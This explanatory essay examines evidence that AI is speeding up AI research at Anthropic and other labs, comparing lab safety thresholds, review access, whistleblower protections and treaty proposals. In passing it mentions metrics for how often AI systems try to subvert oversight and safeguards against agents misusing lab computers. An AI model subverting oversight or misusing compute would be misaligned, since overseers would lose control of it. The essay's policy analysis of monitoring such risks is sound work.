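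Staff estimates are even higher, but there are reasons to distrust them. Anthropic employees reported that Mythos made them four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that the company would then value having AI as much as having staff who did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

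METR had already shown that such impressions can be wrong. In a 2025 trial, it assigned experienced open-source developers to do tasks with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it, according to METR's summary on the website of the mathematics video maker 3Blue1Brown.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR could not get a reliable result for later ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a larger trial, begun in August 2025, in which 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The data therefore left out the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR considered its new estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI helps. The earlier trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI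 helps them, but it is poor evidence that AI doesn't help in late 2026.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure progress itself, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on the question so far. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

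The main figure is an acceleration factor, the current rate of progress divided by an earlier one. METR based it on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave METR factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the factor from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and make 1.9 too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The best models also score near the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, so further gains are hard to see.

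The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise steady pace. That reading is difficult to support when the internal models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speedup, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that share applies to the part of the factor above 1, AI alone would raise the rate to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The same calculation with the all-developer factor gives 1.3. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

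The study found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. For example, METR found in March that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a standard benchmark's tests (METR, *Notes*).

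#### How much labour a doubling takes

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Models improve through better software and more training compute, she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If each used to add one unit of progress a year, the total was two. To reach four while compute still adds one, software has to add three, so software research must go three times as fast. If software used to contribute two-thirds of the total, software research must go 2.5 times as fast.

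Researchers also need chips for experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas model, tripling the pace of software research with no extra chips takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speedup and gets a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because the easy ideas are running out faster. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. However, much of her result comes from the model's assumptions, and METR's own trial is a reason to be wary of the staff's figure.

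A sceptic can use the same numbers to argue that if ten times the labour only doubles progress, chips are limiting research considerably, as Erdil and Barnett predicted. In the first example, doubling total progress again would require software to add seven units a year instead of three. That would take 49 times the original labour, more than five times what the first doubling needed, even if new ideas don't get harder to find.

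But the numbers are also evidence against a low ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up software research. If extra labour could at most double the pace, Anthropic could not have reached 2.5 or 3 times. If the true factor is 1.4, however, software research would need to go only 1.8 times as fast, which is below that ceiling.

### Google DeepMind and the longer trend

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant speedup in the company's own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported that the company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google put down to more compute and organisational investment.

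Weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the phrase covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next model, which is far from a loop that runs without people. A lab can use AI heavily in this way, and release models more often as a result, without its capability index rising any faster. Progress at Google may also have sped up during the autumn. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but the index stops in October and could miss such a change.

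The two labs may differ. Anthropic's steeper line could reflect earlier or heavier use of coding agents, a slow reference period, or benchmarks that suit its models. The factor of 1.9 is a finding about Anthropic alone until someone with METR's level of access studies Google.

Progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with automation. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up, apparently when reasoning models arrived in 2024. People invented those models, with AI doing little of the research. Anthropic likewise credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. A law triggered by acceleration alone would have treated a human idea as automation, so a usable rule has to cover the cause of the change as well as its size. By Cotra's account, Anthropic's own safety policy covers both, because its threshold requires progress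 at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause.

### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research have changed quickly. In February 2026 Kwa published a simple model, described in METR's list of notes, in which AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. After METR's study, Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year.

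Todd's method assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work already automated. AI's share of the work has risen steeply, but companies automate the easy tasks first, and METR found that AI could not yet do the most important ones alone. Even so, forecasters who expected slow change have lately been wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. That would be sooner than the *AI 2027* team has projected, and it depends on the bottlenecks not slowing progress.

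### The sceptical case at a factor of two

Even if METR's central estimate is right, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that society adopts AI slowly. METR measured benchmark scores at one company, and hospitals would not retrain their staff twice as fast just because a model improved twice as fast. Rules on how AI is used, liability for harm and stronger defences would be worth having at any rate of progress. But slow adoption elsewhere is no longer much of a reason to leave the labs' research without oversight, because the labs are adopting AI within months.

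A weaker form of the argument from chips still holds. A factor near 2 would show that AI can speed up research substantially before it can replace researchers, and without faster growth in training compute. It would not show that r is above 1, or that the next doubling will be as easy. The evidence therefore can't rule out an intelligence explosion, but Erdil and Barnett may still be right that chips will prevent one.

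However, faster research can matter to legislators even without an explosion. At twice the old pace, a lab would make three years' worth of progress in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's powers took effect.

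## Whether a government could see the threshold crossed and act in time

A law has to define automated research before officials can notice that a lab has achieved it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count as recursive self-improvement, and whether it would count if the agent also ran the experiments and picked the best results. Lorica separates a single, bounded improvement from a change to the process that produces later improvements. A better pipeline is both, because the lab will use it to train every later model. A law that counted such improvements would probably cover every frontier lab today, but ignoring them could mean missing a long series of changes that together automated most of the research.

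### The labs' own thresholds

Three leading labs answer this question in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they handle severe risks. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Their thresholds depend on how much of the researchers' work AI could do, or how much it speeds up progress, rather than on the mere use of an AI tool.

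| Lab and level | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Tighter security, logs of all critical AI development, published risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
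| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially accelerated progress from historical rates | Stronger security; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with much stronger security |

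A lab progressing at twice its previous rate could be over Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nobody could say whether it was over Google's threshold, because Google puts no number on "substantially".

Anthropic's definition is the most exact. Progress has doubled when a lab achieves in one year what would take two at the baseline rate. Because gains multiply, a lab whose training compute and efficiency each grew threefold a year would have a baseline of ninefold growth a year (3 × 3), and the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9²). To meet the definition, the rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

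Anthropic has clarified this threshold twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In April it explained that readers could have taken "doubling" to mean either overall progress or the productivity of researchers. These differ greatly, since Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes about ten times the labour. In July Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which new ideas become so scarce that progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it steady. The pace is then double what it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress is not accelerating. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A law that copied the February wording would have needed two amendments within five months.

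The labs also differ in what they promise to do. Only OpenAI's Critical level requires a halt, and the company may change that. In August 2026 it determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached a critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also requires a halt at that threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. There may be good reasons to revise a document from April 2025, but a company can release itself from a voluntary threshold by changing it.

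Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead, or if every rival at the same level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In a close race with careless rivals, it would only "strongly consider" pausing. Google DeepMind asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it uses such a model to automate AI research, but not before it develops the model further. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgment with little accountability to anyone else.

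### A close call at Anthropic

The summer of 2026 showed how hard it is to tell whether a lab has crossed even a carefully defined threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered its models as of 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported Anthropic's public conclusion that AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its speed.

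Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2, and that it thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

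The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's later study estimated the acceleration at about 1.9, but the team was not unanimous, and Brinsa reports that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. With a range that wide, a lab and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether the lab had crossed a legal threshold of 2. A statute would therefore have to specify a standard of proof as well as a number. A duty that began when crossing was plausible would probably have applied to Anthropic in July, but if the government had to show that crossing was more likely than not, the question might still be in dispute.

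Cotra goes further than METR and concludes from its study that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR was harsher about the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. That report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". More seriously, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. An official relying on the report alone would have reached the correct conclusion without enough evidence to support it.

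Better surveys would help, but the tests are becoming too easy to measure further progress. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability have hit the same ceiling as the benchmarks in METR's study. This is especially serious for a threshold based on acceleration, because a model whose progress was speeding up would appear to slow down as it approached a perfect score.

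### Who gets to see the evidence

METR could see far more than any official has the power to demand, but Anthropic's redactions kept much of it from the public. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR thought the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

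Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details from competitors, and arguably from the public, since publishing methods that speed up research would make the problem worse. That reason is weaker for a government agency that can protect trade secrets, as drug and banking regulators routinely do. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get around the redactions once, at one company, but a regulator would need the same data from every frontier lab several times a year.

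The terms of access also vary between reviews. For an October review of a different part of the August report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed those terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and said that the company made no redactions. They worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight.

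Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and its public report omits information that matters. The company therefore decides whether the threshold has been crossed, which is the judgment an outsider would be most useful for checking. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can also request a review, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic gave METR access anyway, but a less cooperative lab in the same position could have refused.

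METR published its finding on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date that the risk report covered. If Anthropic really was progressing at twice its old rate, then by the time the public learned of it, the company had made as much further progress as it used to make in 32 weeks. The delay is also longer than Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

### What a government could measure

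Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, concluded that such research could cause major strategic surprise and that existing evidence was inadequate for tracking it. The experts disagreed about where automation would lead, and the report warned that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because people with different assumptions can interpret the same data differently. For example, if AI did 90% of a lab's research and progress barely sped up, one expert could conclude that the remaining 10% was a permanent bottleneck, while another could expect it to be automated soon. CSET recommended that governments improve their access to information from the labs.

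*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes metrics that include how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems try to subvert oversight, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to people. An auditor could check the capital share against payroll records and chip invoices, much as with training compute. But that share would also rise if chips became more expensive or experiments grew larger, so a rise would be better treated as a reason to look inside the lab than as proof of automation. Time records measure automation more directly, although a researcher who supervises twenty agents while writing a paper may struggle to say how much time went to each task.

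*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, starts from the red line that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024. It recommends safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate AI development and for when they significantly accelerate it. A lab can meet either condition without the other. Replacing most of its staff with agents to save money would weaken human oversight even if the lab progressed no faster. If it instead doubled its pace with people still making every important decision, there would be less time to prepare defences. A law that measured only speed or only automation would therefore miss one of the two dangers that IFP described.

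Once a lab met either condition, it would have to understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested, detect agents that misuse its computers, protect its software from theft and promptly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks. The reporting duty would let officials learn of a danger from the lab, but only if the lab recognised it.

None of these measures works if the law applies to a model only once it is released to customers. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made this argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). A lab has good reason to use its best model for its own research first, and if that research goes well, it has even more reason to keep the model to itself. Progress could then accelerate inside the company while its public products gave little sign of it. Stix and colleagues therefore want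 safety frameworks to cover internal deployment, and labs to share information about it with governments.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use of models, and Google DeepMind's framework treats the automation of AI research as a high-risk internal deployment. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any it has already analysed. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes that determination, so the deadline does not limit how long it can use the model beforehand.

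Lorica describes more drastic proposals that would require three to nine months of public use before a lab could use a model for internal research. Release would then be a meaningful trigger for oversight again, because labs could not skip it. Lorica doubts this would work, since public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a lab's research tools and training systems. The requirement would also push labs to release models that might be safer kept inside the lab.

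### What employees can report

Staff, like the whistleblower in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, may know that a lab has crossed a threshold months before an inspector does. Real employees have some whistleblower protection, but it is poorly suited to disclosures about automated research.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A research engineer who notices that agents now choose most of the experiments might fall outside that group. Even a safety employee might not be protected unless the company had broken its published framework,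 because they might not be able to show that automation alone was a specific danger.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, would cover contractors as well as employees and apply in every state. It would protect reports of security vulnerabilities and of failures to deal with substantial dangers to public safety. It is still a bill, so it does not yet fill the gaps in SB 53.

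A dispute at OpenAI illustrates one of those gaps. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. According to the Associated Press, Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Outsiders can't yet tell whose account is right. Either way, SB 53 does not include outside evaluators among the recipients it lists, so a law that relied on evaluators would also need to protect the people who talk to them.

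Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who report breaches of its policy, and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. However, since July it has no longer had to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, only with at least 200 employees. The company says some of the information is too sensitive to circulate more widely. Limiting who sees the reports reduces the risk of leaks to competitors, but it also means fewer people could notice that a public report had left something out.

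### Acting before automation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned for years that superintelligence could cause human extinction, thinks governments should act before AI research is automated. If automated research leads to an intelligence explosion, a government that starts to act only once it sees the threshold crossed may not finish in time. It would have to confirm the finding, choose a response and persuade rival countries to do the same. METR's finding took sixteen weeks to publish, and publication would be only the first step.

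In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Countries would move any cluster more powerful than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities that inspectors could watch, and would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI applications.

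The advantage of this design is that it hardly depends on measuring how automated a lab is. Inspectors can count chips, and a million automated researchers would need a great many of them. The agreement would also monitor what the chips do after training, so it would cover work that an ordinary training-compute threshold misses.

The drawbacks would be serious. The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and the model in the first section's worked example would exceed it 120 times over. Companies would have to stop building larger models, which would delay or prevent any advances those models could have brought to medicine and science. The ban on research would also raise Lorica's question again, for academics as well as companies, because officials would have to decide which papers on training methods were dangerous.

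Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also accept that advances in AI could make it less effective. At the rate of improvement assumed in the first section, a training run at the legal limit would, after three years, match one that takes 8×10^24 FLOP today. The research ban is meant to prevent this, so the limit on training runs, which is the easiest part of the agreement to check, would depend on the ban, which is the hardest part to define.

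Ball and Amodei have both argued, for different reasons, that rules written too early are likely to be bad. Anthropic's record supports this. Its first policy, in 2023, made a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help a trigger for stronger safeguards. By October 2024 the company had decided that the ability levels it first had in mind did not require those safeguards, and it changed the trigger to a prompt for further testing. A company can fix such a mistake by publishing a new version of its policy, but a treaty between rivals would be much harder to amend, and nobody would see the benefits it had prevented if it were too strict.

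But waiting does not guarantee a better rule. Anthropic added its threshold for automated AI research in the same October 2024 update and was still revising the definition 21 months later, on 8 July 2026. METR thinks the company's models may have crossed the threshold by the following week.
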